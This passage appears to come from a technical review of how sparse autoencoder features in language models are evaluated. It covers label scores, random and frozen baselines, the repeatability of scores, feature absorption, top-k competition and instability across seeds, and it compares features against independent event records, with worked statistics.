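A low score can mean that the label is bad or that the feature has no clear meaning. Paulo and Belrose's intruder test helps to tell which. If people can pick out the intruder but the label scores badly, the label needs rewriting.

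### Easy and hard silent examples

The choice of silent examples matters as much as the choice of firings. Suppose that all 2,000 firings are in chat messages, which make up 5% of the text, and that someone labels the feature "chat message". A perfect scorer accepts every firing and rejects the 95% of silent tokens outside chat messages, which gives a score of 0.98, far above the 0.70 for "duplicate message". Yet the feature fires on only 4% of the tokens in chat messages, so the label predicts very poorly where it fires.

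Now suppose the silent examples all come from chat messages too.

| Silent examples | "Chat message" | "Duplicate message" |
|---|---|---|
| Random text | 0.98 | 0.70 |
| Other chat messages | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| Duplicates that the feature misses | 0.50 | 0.20 |

The vague label's score drops to chance. The more specific label keeps its score because duplicates are rare among the silent chat messages. In the bottom row, the silent examples are the 200 duplicates that the feature misses. That test is deliberately unfair, but it shows that the choice of silent examples alone can lower a label's score from 0.70 to 0.20.

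Silent examples are usually chosen at random, and these are nearly always easy to tell from examples where the feature fires. Paulo and colleagues note that most features fire in less than 0.1% of the text, so a random silent passage rarely contains the word the feature responds to. The test then can't show whether the feature fires on that word everywhere or only in one context. Paulo and colleagues suggest taking silent examples from features with similar directions, and cite earlier work in which many labels could not distinguish a feature from its neighbours.

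A useful report would give the accuracy on firing and silent examples separately, and include a second test whose silent examples come from the same kind of text as the firing ones.

### Random labels and untrained SAEs

Paulo and colleagues ran two controls. When they gave features random labels, the median score was 0.51, so the scorer was relying on the label for its answers. When they labelled the features of an untrained SAE with random weights, the median scores were 0.55 for fuzzing and 0.54 for detection, compared with 0.76 and 0.74 for the trained SAE.

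Label scores can distinguish a trained SAE from one that has learned nothing, but they work much less well when part of the system is trained and the rest is random.

### SAEs trained on random networks

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs in the normal way, but on language models whose weights were random. If label scores measured what a network had learned, these SAEs should have scored badly. The models were from the Pythia family and had between 70 million and about 7 billion parameters. Heap and colleagues compared five versions of each:

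- the normal trained model;
- the model with every weight replaced by random noise, with the same mean and variance as the trained weights;
- the same, but keeping the trained embeddings, the table that turns each token into numbers at the start;
- the model as it was before any training;
- a control, in which the trained model received new random numbers for every token, so the same word looked different each time.

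One study labelled 100 features from each SAE and scored the labels mainly by fuzzing. In the largest model, the trained and random versions had overlapping scores, while the control scored near chance. In the smallest models, the random versions scored lower, which fits Bricken and colleagues' 2023 finding that label scores could distinguish trained one-layer networks from random ones.

A random network can score well because it processes each word consistently and preserves information about which word is present. An SAE can therefore find features that fire on single words, and labels such as "the word 'regards'" are easy to write and check. Scores fell sharply in the control, which removed this consistency.

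Heap and colleagues found a sign that the features did differ. They measured how widely each feature's activation was spread over different tokens:

H = −Σ p log₂ p

Here p is the share of the feature's total strength that falls on each token. A feature that fires only on "regards" has H = 0, and one that fires equally on eight different tokens has H = 3. In trained models, H grew in later layers, as one would expect if later features respond to more abstract things, but in the random models it stayed low. The label scores did not reflect this difference.

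The result weakens claims about what a network represents, because a high score is no evidence that the network learned anything. The labels can still correctly describe when features fire, as with a feature in a random network that fires on "regards". Heap and colleagues explicitly do not claim that SAEs on trained models find nothing more than SAEs on random ones, and they tested only one family of models, with 100 features per SAE. They recommend random networks as a routine comparison.

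### SAEs with frozen parts

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the trained language model and restricted the SAE instead. They built three baselines:

- Frozen decoder: every feature's direction is random and never changes. The encoder trains normally.
- Soft-frozen decoder: each direction starts at random and can move, but its cosine similarity with its starting point must stay at 0.8 or above. The encoder trains normally.
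- Frozen encoder: the encoder weights are random and fixed. Training changes only the firing thresholds and the decoder.

The main experiments used layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, with 73,728 features in each SAE. GPT-4o mini wrote a label for each of 200 random features, based on up to 15 examples on which the feature fired strongly. Another copy of the model then used the label to judge whether the feature fired on each of 100 passages. The feature had fired at various strengths on 50 of them, and the other 50 were random passages on which it had not fired. The fully trained SAE scored 0.90, and the best baseline, the soft-frozen decoder, scored 0.87 or 0.88.

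The table shows three other measures for one type of SAE. Explained variance is the share of the variation in the activations that the SAE reproduces. Probing measures how accurately one feature identifies a concept, such as the sentiment of a text, and guessing scores 0.5. Editing measures whether someone can change one fact in the model's output, such as the country Paris is in, without changing others.

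| SAE | Explained variance | Probing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

No single baseline in Korznikov and colleagues' study came close to trained SAEs on every measure. Their conclusion that the baselines match trained SAEs is too strong, because they quote the best baseline for each measure. Across two models and three layers, with three training runs per SAE, trained SAEs were significantly better in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 for probing and 20 of 30 for editing. The gaps in the downstream scores are still uncomfortably small.

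The soft-frozen decoder is also less random than its name suggests. A direction can keep 0.8 of its random start and add 0.6 of something learned, since 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. Its cosine similarity with the learned part is then 0.6, whereas two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the chance of any starting direction being within 0.8 of a given true one is about 10⁻³¹⁶, which rules out a close match but not a partial one.

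The encoder matters more than the decoder direction for label scores, because the label test measures only when a feature fires, and the encoder determines that. Both decoder baselines had a trained encoder. In the baseline with a random encoder, only about 30% of features scored above 0.7. That is still a lot for features with random response patterns, and it is similar to the finding that annotators saw meaning in random directions in BERT. These scores are also much worse than an average of 0.90.

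A feature can have a high label score even when its direction is mostly arbitrary. This matters for steering a model with the feature or claiming that the network uses that direction, but much less for finding duplicate messages, because the feature can still fire in the right places.

### Recovering planted features

To see whether SAEs find the true components of activations, Korznikov and colleagues made artificial activations whose components they knew. They generated 3,200 random directions in a space of 100 dimensions. For each artificial activation, they switched on about 20 of these at random, gave each a strength, and added them up. They then trained four kinds of SAE, each with 3,200 features and about 20 active at once, so the SAE had the right size and sparsity from the start. For each planted direction v, they found the SAE direction d most similar to it:

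recovery(v) = max over d of (v · d) ÷ (‖v‖ ‖d‖)

In the more realistic version, some planted features were thousands of times more common than others. All four SAEs explained about 71% of the variance, but three of them recovered only 7% to 9% of the 3,200 planted features. The fourth, a top-k SAE, recovered 43%.

Almost all the recovered features were among the most common, which largely explains how so few could account for so much of the variance. With the frequencies Korznikov and colleagues chose, the most common 7% to 9% of features produce 50% to 59% of all firings. An SAE that learns these and approximates the rest will have a low reconstruction error.

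When every planted feature was equally common, the top-k SAE recovered 99.9% of them. The other three SAEs recovered almost none, though they still explained about 67% of the variance. The top-k SAE's advantage may not carry over to real models. In Gemma, frozen versions of the top-k SAE also came close to the trained version.

The result is strong evidence that an SAE can reconstruct its input well without finding the right features. It is weaker evidence about how many features real SAEs miss, because the planted features were independent and pointed in random directions, while the concepts in a language model are often related. Korznikov and colleagues think realistic correlations would only make recovery harder, but that probably depends on the correlations. They describe their findings as a critique of how people evaluate SAEs, "not a verdict against SAEs as a paradigm".

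An SAE is most likely to miss rare features. This pattern is more useful than the percentage to someone looking for an event, because many events worth finding are rare.

### How repeatable the scores are

Even without random baselines, a label score is useful only if a second test gives a similar answer. van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, repeated label tests on SAEs for two models, Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B, changing one part of the procedure at a time. They measured repeatability with the intraclass correlation:

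ICC = variance between features ÷ (variance between features + variance within the same feature across repeats)

A value near 1 means that features keep their scores from one test to the next. Values below 0.5 count as poor. A value near zero means that scores on one test barely predict which features will score well on the next. Each cell gives the value for Pythia, then for Apertus.

| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing |
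|---|---|---|---|
| Random draw of examples | −0.02, −0.05 | 0.18, 0.07 | 0.35, 0.16 |
| Collection of text | 0.03, 0.16 | 0.15, 0.41 | 0.08, 0.02 |
| Explainer | 0.57, 0.44 | 0.75, 0.85 | 0.30, 0.13 |
| Wording of the label | 0.86, 0.93 | 0.82, 0.93 | 0.24, 0.27 |

Changing the examples made scores far less reliable than changing the explainer or rewording the label did. Fuzzing was unreliable even when only the wording changed, which is worrying because it agreed best with people in the earlier study. A score can reasonably change between text collections, since a feature may mean something different in computer code, but scores were also unstable between two collections of general web text.

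Mean detection scores on Pythia stayed between 0.655 and 0.688 across four text collections, but these averages hid how unstable the rankings of individual features were. The ten features with the highest detection or simulation scores in one random draw overlapped with the top ten from another draw about as much as chance would predict. Choosing the "most interpretable" features from one run therefore mostly selects features that scored well by luck.

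Small samples could explain some of this. For the duplicate-message feature, the standard error of the detection score is about 0.08 with ten random firings and 0.02 with a hundred. The ICC is also low whenever features have similar true scores, even if each measurement is fairly precise. Van der Ben and colleagues used one scorer and one layer per model, so scores could be more or less stable in other set-ups.

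They recommend repeating the test with several random draws and treating the scores with caution if the ICC is below 0.5 or the top features overlap less than twice as much as expected by chance. They also want papers to report the text collection, how many examples they used and how they chose them, the number of draws, and the explainer. Comparing the wording of labels can't replace repeating the test, because labels stayed similar even when their scores changed a lot.

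Chanin (2026) audited SAEBench, the standard set of tests for comparing whole SAEs, in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* Five runs of its label test on the same SAE, with different random seeds, averaged 0.839 with a standard deviation of 0.004. Two SAEs' scores would need to differ by about 0.016 for one run of each to separate them reliably. This is compatible with van der Ben and colleagues' results, because an average over many features can be steady while the individual scores vary.

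If the frozen-SAE experiment had the same noise level, its gap of 0.03 would probably be real, though small. That experiment used the same layer of the same model, but different SAEs and only one run of the label test.

The label score has low noise, but it can still miss differences between SAEs. Chanin trained four versions of an SAE that differed in one setting, with three random seeds each. Only seven of 34 measures could confidently separate the effect of that setting from the effects of seed and training stage, and the label score was not one of them. Two other SAEBench measures, which test how removing selected features affects simple classifiers, did worse. With 500 features removed, both gave SAEs lower scores the longer they trained. Chanin recommends abandoning both.

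The most reliable alternative was a probing test that uses 113 datasets instead of five. Chanin also compared several measures with the known quality of SAEs trained on planted features. This check could not include label scores because artificial activations have no text to label.

### Replies from defenders of SAEs

In *The Sparse Autoencoders bubble has popped, but they are still promising*, agarriga calls the view that SAEs don't work "an overcorrection".

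Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, offer evidence that some failures come from labels. An earlier benchmark, AxBench, had found SAE features worse than simple methods at steering a model towards a concept. Jørgensen and Hansen replaced the labels that language models had written with tags that people had put on posts in 11 Stack Exchange forums, such as "baseball". They checked how often each feature fired in each post and matched features to tags with a version of F1:

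F1 = 2TP ÷ (2TP + w × FP + FN)

TP counts the tagged posts that the feature picks out, FP the untagged posts it picks out, and FN the tagged posts it misses. The weight w adjusts the score to what it would be if every tag were equally rare, appearing on one post in a thousand. For a tag on 5% of posts, w is about 53, so false positives lower the score a lot. The detection test instead makes firings common, at half of its examples, which is how "chat message" could score 0.98.

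With these labels, SAE steering came close to LoRA, a common fine-tuning method, though prompting the model still worked better. The comparison somewhat favours this method because it used only the 50 best matches that passed the filters, one of which tested the feature's effect on the output. It also used a separate steering strength for each feature, while AxBench used one for all. Still, a feature that fails under a machine-written label may do well under a better one.

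In *Position*, Peng, Movva and colleagues accept many of the negative results but think they concern the wrong task. They think SAEs may be less effective for acting on known concepts but are especially good for discovering unknown ones. The planted-feature result doesn't refute this, because an SAE that finds 9% of the features could still turn up something new, and a researcher can check each discovery against the text. But the result does mean that the absence of a feature for an event is very weak evidence that the network doesn't represent the event.

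## Finding the events a feature misses

Every example on a dashboard is a text on which the feature fired, so reading more examples or sampling better across the range of firing strengths won't reveal the events it missed. A label based on those examples has the same gap. The label "duplicate message" could accurately describe every firing of a feature that doesn't fire on most duplicates.

The value of a feature's silence as evidence therefore depends on its recall, which the examples don't show. Bayes' rule gives the relationship:

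odds of an event after silence = odds before × (1 − recall) ÷ (1 − false alarm rate)

Here the false alarm rate is the share of texts without the event on which the feature fires. Suppose a chat transcript has a 50% chance of containing a duplicate message, and the false alarm rate is very low. If the feature's recall is 80% and the feature doesn't fire, the chance falls to 17%. If its recall is 20%, the chance falls only to 44%.

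### Writing new texts like the old ones

The obvious way to look for misses is to write texts that fit the label and see whether the feature fires. But if it stays silent, either the feature missed a case or the label was wrong, and the test can't tell us which. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, avoid this by leaving the label out. They call the result the feature's sensitivity, and measure it as follows:

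1. Run two million tokens of general text through the language model. For each feature, collect 15 examples, each made up of a token on which it fired and the ten tokens on either side. Ten are the strongest examples, and the other five are a random draw that favours strong firings.
2. Drop the feature if it has fewer than 15 examples, or if it still fires on less than 90% of the shortened passages.
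3. Give the 15 examples, with the firing tokens marked, to GPT-4.1-mini, an OpenAI model. Ask it for new texts that keep whatever the examples have in common and vary only in the ways the examples vary.
4. Run ten of these new texts through the language model. The sensitivity is the share on which the feature fires.

For a feature that fired on the word "resource" in code and programming questions, GPT-4.1-mini wrote a question about the resource directory of a Python web application. When the researchers added automatic labels to the prompt, its texts were less likely to activate the features, apparently because some labels were too general.

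They applied the method to 10,000 of the roughly one million features in an SAE for Gemma-2-2B. Only 2,061 passed the filters in step 2. Most of these had high sensitivity, but some with good labels did not. Of the 1,347 features with a label score of at least 0.9, 82 (6%) fired on half or fewer of the new texts, and 23 (2%) fired on a fifth or fewer.

Eight features had label scores above 0.9 and a sensitivity of zero. Tian and colleagues caution that three of them may have failed because the new texts started with the word meant to trigger the feature. Such texts provide no earlier context for a feature that needs it. Across all the new texts, 1.5% began this way and about 30% had five or fewer tokens before the key word. Failures were more common when few tokens came before the key word. Ten texts per feature is also a small sample. A feature that fires on a quarter of such texts would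 miss all ten about 6% of the time.

The misses seem real. Without knowing where each text came from, human judges compared 62 new texts that had failed to activate a feature with real examples of that feature. They rated 79% of the new texts indistinguishable from the real examples, and gave 83% of real examples the same rating. They rated only one of the new texts unrelated.

Larger SAEs had lower average sensitivity. It was 0.92 to 0.94 for SAEs with about 65,000 features and 0.85 to 0.87 for those with about a million, so the share of misses roughly doubled. The same trend appeared in seven types of SAE. These averages probably overstate the SAEs' sensitivity, because the filters removed 51% of the features at the smaller size and 79% at the larger one. The filters remove rare features and those that depend on distant text. A feature for duplicate messages might well be removed, since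 a window of 21 tokens would usually cut off the first copy.

Sensitivity also differs from recall on an event. If a feature fires only on repeated greetings, GPT-4.1-mini will write more repeated greetings, and the feature could score 1.0 while missing every repeated order or complaint. Low sensitivity is a clear warning, but high sensitivity shows only that the feature fires reliably on texts like those it already catches.

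### Splitting and absorption

Training can divide one concept among several features, which makes some misses follow a pattern. In feature splitting, narrow features replace a general one. *Tree SAE* (2026) gives the example of separate features for commas and question marks, with none for punctuation as a whole. In feature absorption, the general feature exists but fails to activate in some cases where a more specific feature activates instead.

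In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) discovered absorption by studying the first letters of words, which anyone can check without looking at a feature. They trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads the network's activations, to recognise the first letter of each token, then looked for the SAE feature closest to the probe for each letter. In one SAE for Gemma-2-2B, feature 6510 appeared to mean "starts with S" and had an F1 of 0.81, but it did not fire on "short".

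The model could still spell "short", and the probe detected the information in its activations. A different feature, number 1085, fired on "short", "SHORT" and similar forms. Its direction had a cosine similarity of only 0.12 to the "starts with S" probe, about a fifth of the main feature's. But it fired about five times as strongly, so it added about as much of the "starts with S" direction as the main feature normally would. Removing feature 1085 hurt the model's spelling of "short" far more than removing any other feature did. When Chanin and colleagues removed only the part of its direction that didn't match the probe, there was no significant effect.

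The penalty on active features explains why training produces this arrangement. Let s be the direction for "starts with S" and h the direction for everything else about "short". The network's activation is s + h, and an SAE can rebuild it in two ways:

- One feature has direction s and another has direction h. Both fire, and the penalty is 2λ.
- One feature has direction s + h and fires alone, while the general feature stays silent. The penalty is λ.

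When a specific feature occurs only alongside a general one, an SAE can represent the pair by activating a feature for each or by activating a single feature that encodes both. Both options reconstruct the activation perfectly, but the second activates fewer features, so training for sparsity favors it. In a toy experiment, Chanin and colleagues planted a general feature that was present 25% of the time and a specific one that was present 5% of the time, always with the general one. The SAE's version of the general feature fired only when the specific one was absent. Its precision was perfect, but its recall was 80%, because it fired in 20 of every 25 cases. When the planted features were independent, the SAE recovered them all.

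When a feature doesn't fire, absorption makes that even weaker evidence that the event is absent than the feature's recall suggests. If a feature with 80% recall missed duplicates at random, it would miss all three duplicates in a transcript less than 1% of the time. But if it misses every repeated greeting because another feature fires on greetings instead, it will always miss all three when they are repeated greetings. DECODE's users came across a feature for words beginning with "sta" that didn't fire on "state", which looks like the same problem.

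Splitting is easier to deal with. In another of the SAEs, one feature fired on tokens starting with a lower-case "l" and another on tokens starting with a capital "L". Neither feature alone covers both cases, but someone who reads their examples will quickly see that they belong together.

To measure how common absorption is, Chanin and colleagues looked for tokens that the probe classified correctly but on which none of the main features for that letter were active. They counted a token as absorbed if one other feature had by far the largest effect on the model's answer and pointed at least slightly in the probe's direction.

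absorption rate = absorbed tokens ÷ tokens the probe classified correctly

"A is for Absorption" reports absorption in every language-model SAE tested, with higher rates in SAEs that were wider or had fewer active features. Its measure undercounts absorption because it leaves out cases where several features absorb together or where the main feature still fires weakly. The measure also can't be used in the last third or so of the model's layers, where the spelling information has already moved to a different token.

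*HiPACE* (2026) gives a formula for a related failure, in which a general feature survives and the specific ones disappear. Suppose an activation combines k specific concepts of one family, such as apple, banana and pear, and each differs from the general concept "fruit" by a separate component of length α. Using only the general feature costs one penalty, λ, plus a squared error of kα². Using k specific features costs kλ with no error. The general feature is cheaper when

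λ > α²k ÷ (k − 1)

When α is 0.5, the threshold is 0.5 with two concepts present and about 0.31 with five. A text that mentions many fruits is therefore more likely to activate only a "fruit" feature. With one concept present there is no threshold, and the specific feature always activates instead of the general one, as it did for "short".

More training data doesn't seem to solve the problem. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on 5 million to 500 million tokens, and those trained on less data often had less absorption. Making the SAE wider tends to produce narrower versions of existing features instead of new concepts, according to *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025). Changing the training objective is more promising. *C²R* (2026) attributes both splitting and absorption to penalties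 applied to one activation at a time, and reports that a penalty for inconsistency across activations reduces both significantly without worse reconstruction. But a design that reduces absorption may still miss events in other ways. In tests by Tian and colleagues, Matryoshka SAEs, which are meant to avoid the problems of large SAEs, also lost sensitivity as they grew.

### When other features take the available places

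In a top-k SAE, only the k highest-scoring features stay active on each token, so a feature can go silent because others score higher. Suppose k is 64 and the duplicate-message feature ranks 60th on a message. Someone sends the same message again with a web address and some emoji added, and ten more features now score above the duplicate-message feature. It drops to 70th and goes silent, although its own score hasn't changed.

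Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, tested how often this happens. They had GPT-4o paraphrase short texts, checked the paraphrases by hand, and measured how many of the features that fired on the original also fired on the paraphrase. They focused on rare features, defined as those that fire on 0.5% to 5% of activations. They trained SAEs for GPT-2 with three values of k and three widths, and the table gives averages across the widths. A near-tie means the scores just above and just below the cutoff differ by less than 0.01.

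| Features allowed to fire (k) | Share of rare-feature firings that survived | Texts with a near-tie at the cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 64.5% | 10% |
| 64 | 59.1% | 27% |
| 128 | 49.7% | 54% |

Width made almost no difference. A larger budget doesn't necessarily give rare features a better chance, because scores are closer together further down the ranking, so a small change in wording is enough to reorder them. Firings nearest the cutoff disappeared after a paraphrase 94% of the time, compared with 0.6% for those furthest above it.

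These results don't show that a larger k makes an SAE miss more events, because a larger k also lets in more weak firings. Those are the easiest to lose, so they could lower the average even if every strong firing survived. Tian and colleagues found the opposite trend, with higher average sensitivity in SAEs that had more active features, perhaps partly because they used mostly strong examples and didn't focus on rare features.

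The experiment also differs from ordinary use because Huang and colleagues averaged the activations over each text before measuring which features fired. Some drops may be correct, since a feature that responds to particular words should stop firing when a paraphrase replaces them. Their averages leave out features rarer than 0.5%, so they would exclude our duplicate-message feature, which fires on 0.2% of tokens.

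Their repair adds a term to the training loss. For each feature that fires on the original text, the term is

λ × max(0, γ − (a′ − B))

Here a′ is the feature's score on the paraphrase, B is a smoothed average of the scores of the eight features just below the cutoff, and γ is a small margin. The SAE is penalized unless the feature's score stays clearly above those of the features that could displace it. On 856 texts not used to design the method, the survival rate of rare-feature firings rose from 46.7% to 55.5%, while reconstruction error rose by only about 1%. Simply forcing a wider gap at the cutoff quadrupled the error and made rare features less reliable.

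The repair is only partial, and it doesn't work everywhere. It added 1.7 points in a Qwen model, where 93% of rare-feature firings already survived, and made no clear difference in Gemma-2-9B. It also requires retraining. Someone with a trained top-k SAE could instead read the feature's score before the cutoff and set a separate threshold for it. That would remove the competition for top-k slots, but Huang and colleagues didn't test it, and the extra firings would probably include more false alarms.

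### Features that change from one training run to the next

The features an SAE learns depend partly on its random seed. Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs that differed only in the seed. They paired the features of two SAEs one to one to maximize total similarity, once using encoder directions and once using decoder directions. They counted a feature as shared if it had the same partner in both pairings, with a cosine similarity above 0.7 in each.

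About 30% of the features in an SAE with about 131,000 features for Llama 3 8B were shared between training runs with different seeds, compared with 42% for a smaller SAE on Pythia-160M. When Paulo and Belrose trained nine of the smaller SAEs, about 35% of the features in any one of them had no counterpart in the other eight. Some of these features had good labels. For example, one run had a feature for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, with a detection score of 0.865. The feature matched to it in another run had a cosine similarity of 0.10 and a vague label about single characters in non-English text. Someone who wanted to detect these citations would have found a feature with one seed and possibly none with the other.

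Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) are more optimistic in *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in SAEs*, reporting a consistency of about 0.80 for top-k SAEs on Pythia-160M. But this is the average similarity between paired features, not the share that passes a threshold, and they picked the training settings that gave the most consistent features. Their SAE was also half the size of the Pythia SAE in the other study, and larger SAEs agree less. Consistency was lower for features that fired rarely, which is a problem when looking for rare events. It averaged 0.51 for the rarest features and 0.96 for the most frequent.

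Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues trained 96 top-k SAEs on GPT-2 to measure this for individual features (*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, 2026). About 52% of features reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs, and about 10% reappeared in 5% or fewer. The unstable features fired less often and mattered less for reconstruction. Their labels tended to describe spellings, and 39% of them contained the word "substring", compared with 11% of labels for stable features. SAEs with the older penalty on the sum of strengths had almost no unstable features, but they reconstructed activations less accurately.

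As a group, the unstable features covered much the same region of activation space in every run, but each run divided the region differently, so they weren't simply noise. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this with planted features. Planted features that shared a two-dimensional plane reappeared only about 25% of the time, while nearly all the others reappeared. This explanation fits the data, but they don't claim it accounts for every unstable feature.

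The features an SAE learns also depend on how much data it is trained on. An SAE for Gemma-2-2B trained on 5 million tokens shared only 2% of its features with one trained on 500 million, and an SAE trained on 50 million shared 29%. Both reconstructed the activations nearly as well as the SAE trained on 500 million. Ghosh and colleagues print three examples of matched features, and in two of them the feature has the same number in both SAEs. That would be very unlikely if the SAEs had started from different random weights, so the overlap between fully independent runs may be even lower.

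With the same saved weights, a feature will fire on the same tokens every time, so none of this makes it a worse detector in the SAE where someone found it. But "this feature detects duplicate messages" is a claim about one SAE, and calling the feature *the* model's duplicate-message feature needs more evidence. A researcher who makes the stronger claim should train more SAEs with different seeds and report how often a similar feature appears. Anyone who finds no feature for an event should also train more SAEs before concluding that the method can't find one.

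Repeated training can also distinguish a trained network from a random one, which label scores often fail to do. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, very few of the features were stable across training runs.

They also pooled the features from several runs, removed near-duplicates, and built a new SAE from those that recurred most often. After a little more training, it reconstructed activations about as well as a normal SAE. This method favours common features, so it could discard a feature that detects a rare event.

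### Combining several features

If a concept is spread across several features, the simplest way to combine them is to count an event as detected when any of them fires. This can raise recall and never lowers it, but each feature adds its own false alarms.

The duplicate-message feature catches 800 of 1,000 events and fires 2,000 times. Suppose feature B fires on repeated greetings, C on polite phrases and D on short messages. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume no two of them fire on the same token.

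| Features used | Firings | Events caught | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2,000 | 800 | 40% | 80% |
| With B (200 firings, 120 on new events) | 2,200 | 920 | 42% | 92% |
| With B and C (1,500 more, 50 on new events) | 3,700 | 970 | 26% | 97% |
| With B, C and D (6,000 more, 20 on new events) | 9,700 | 990 | 10% | 99% |

Adding a feature raises the group's precision only if the share of its new firings that fall on events is higher than the group's current precision. B passes this test at 60%, and C fails it at about 3%. Absorbing features often pass. Feature 1085 fires on forms of "short", which all begin with S, so adding it to the "starts with S" feature doesn't lower precision. A feature for dogs that had absorbed "starts with D" would add false positives if it also fired on "puppy".

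One way to find candidates is to collect events on which the main feature does not fire, then list the features that fire on them but rarely elsewhere. Among thousands of features, a few will fire on the missed events by luck, so the group should be chosen on one part of the text and its precision and recall measured on another. Yan and colleagues also worked with groups of related features in their Diplomacy study, though for a different purpose.

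A small classifier can do better than the "any feature" rule by giving each feature a weight. Chanin and colleagues trained classifiers on the best 1 to 15 features for each letter and counted another feature as part of a split if adding it raised F1 by more than 0.03. Adding a second feature clearly raised F1 for "L", because one feature covers the capital letter and the other covers the lower-case letter, but extra features barely helped for "N".

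Absorption can make the group very large. If dozens of common words each have their own feature that has taken over "starts with S", the group has to include them all, and some may be too rare to turn up in the sample of misses. It may then be better to train a linear probe directly on the activations instead of using the SAE. No single feature in the first-letter study matched such a probe. Training a probe takes labelled examples of the event, but so does choosing a good group of features.

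## Comparing features with an independent record of events

Comparing a feature with an event record measures how often the feature fires when the event happens and how often it fires when the event doesn't. The comparison doesn't use a description of the feature, unlike a label score, which measures how well a description fits the feature's firings. Few concepts have a good record, so most of these studies come from games, robots, proteins and weather, where someone can check what happened.

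### The procedure

1. Define the event before reading any of the feature's examples. Write down the unit of counting (a token, a message, a day) and a rule for borderline cases, such as a message resent with a typo corrected.
2. Build the record without the SAE, from a log, a fixed rule, or the judgement of people who can't see where the features fire.
3. Divide the data in two, keeping whole documents, robot runs or storms together. A storm that exists at noon usually still exists at six, so splitting by the hour would put near-copies of the same event in both parts.
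4. On one part, search for the feature and the firing threshold that match the record best.
5. On the other part, measure the precision and recall of that feature at that threshold, and report how common the event is.
6. Shuffle the event labels among the documents or runs and measure again, many times, to see what chance would produce.

The first rule is easy to break without noticing. Someone who has seen the stock phrases among the duplicate-message feature's examples may decide that the event was "repeated text" all along, and that change of definition raises precision from 40% to 100%. The new definition may be a good one, but it needs to be tested on new data.

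Often nobody has kept a log of events, so *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies* builds a record for robots from the arm's movement. One program finds the smallest set of points on the arm's path such that straight lines between them stay within a fixed distance of the real path. Another groups points from the same task by camera image, arm and gripper state, and progress through the task, then drops any group that appears in fewer than half of the attempts. Neither program uses the SAE, but the record leaves out events that don't change the arm's path, such as an object slipping from the gripper.

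### The best of 2,048 features on a short record

Suppose a robot attempts a task 20 times and fails 10 times. Its SAE has 2,048 features, none of which has anything to do with failure, and each fires in any given attempt with a probability of one half. A feature matches an attempt if it fires and the attempt fails, or if it stays silent and the attempt succeeds. The chance that one feature matches at least 17 of the 20 attempts is

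(1,140 + 190 + 20 + 1) ÷ 2²⁰ = 0.13%

where the four numbers count the ways to match exactly 17, 18, 19 and 20 attempts.

| Attempts matched | Chance for one feature | Expected number among 2,048 |
|---|---|---|
| 16 or more | 0.59% | 12.1 |
| 17 or more | 0.13% | 2.6 |
| 18 or more | 0.02% | 0.4 |

There is a 93% chance that at least one feature matches the outcomes of 17 or more of the 20 attempts. Such a feature might fire in eight of the ten failures and one of the ten successes, for a precision of 89% and a recall of 80%. It would look like an excellent failure detector, but it would match only about 10 of 20 new attempts, which is chance level.

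A shuffle test accounts for picking the best of many features only if it repeats the search. If we shuffle the outcomes and test only the feature that the original search picked, it matches 17 or more attempts in just 0.27% of shuffles, so the match seems highly significant. If we repeat the whole search after each shuffle, the best feature matches 17 or more in about 93% of them. Researchers with too little data to split between searching and testing should repeat the search after each shuffle.

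A longer record also helps. With 200 attempts, the best of 2,048 unrelated features would typically match about 124, or 62%. Real features usually fire much less than half the time, and many resemble one another, so the exact figures would differ.

### Games with known rules

Board games provide an exact record with no extra work, because the rules determine the position after every move. In 2024, Karvonen, Wright and colleagues used chess and Othello to evaluate SAEs with two measures. Coverage is the share of a prepared list of board facts that the features capture, and board reconstruction is how well someone can work out the position from the features. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2025) caution in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* that the facts on such lists may matter to a person but not be the ones the network uses. A low score might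 then not reflect a flaw in the SAE. For ordinary language models, spelling provides an equally exact record, which Chanin and colleagues used to discover absorption.

*Interpretable GOHR Agents via Sparse Autoencoders* (Tan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses a game with hidden rules. A small neural network, the agent, clears a board of nine shapes by putting each one in one of four buckets. One of two rules decides which bucket accepts each shape, and every shape has a different bucket under each rule. Circles, for example, go in bucket 0 under one rule and bucket 1 under the other. Nobody tells the agent which rule applies, so it has to try a move and switch to the other rule if the game rejects it.

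The record was a log of the shape and bucket the agent chose in 10,000 held-out decisions. For each shape and each bucket, Tan and colleagues collected every feature with a precision of at least 80% and counted the choice as detected if any of those features fired.

| Choice | Recall of the group | Precision of the group |
|---|---|---|
| Shape (average of four) | 78.5% | 72.2% |
| Bucket (average of four) | 100% | 51.3% |

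A group of features can be much less precise than its members. Suppose five features each fire on 100 decisions. All five fire on the same 80 events, and each has 20 false alarms of its own. Each feature is 80% precise, but together they fire on 180 decisions, so the group's precision is 44%. Tan and colleagues' summary score, which uses only recall, is 1.000 for buckets and 0.824 for shapes. But F1, calculated from the averages in the table, is higher for shapes, at about 0.75 compared with 0.68 for buckets.

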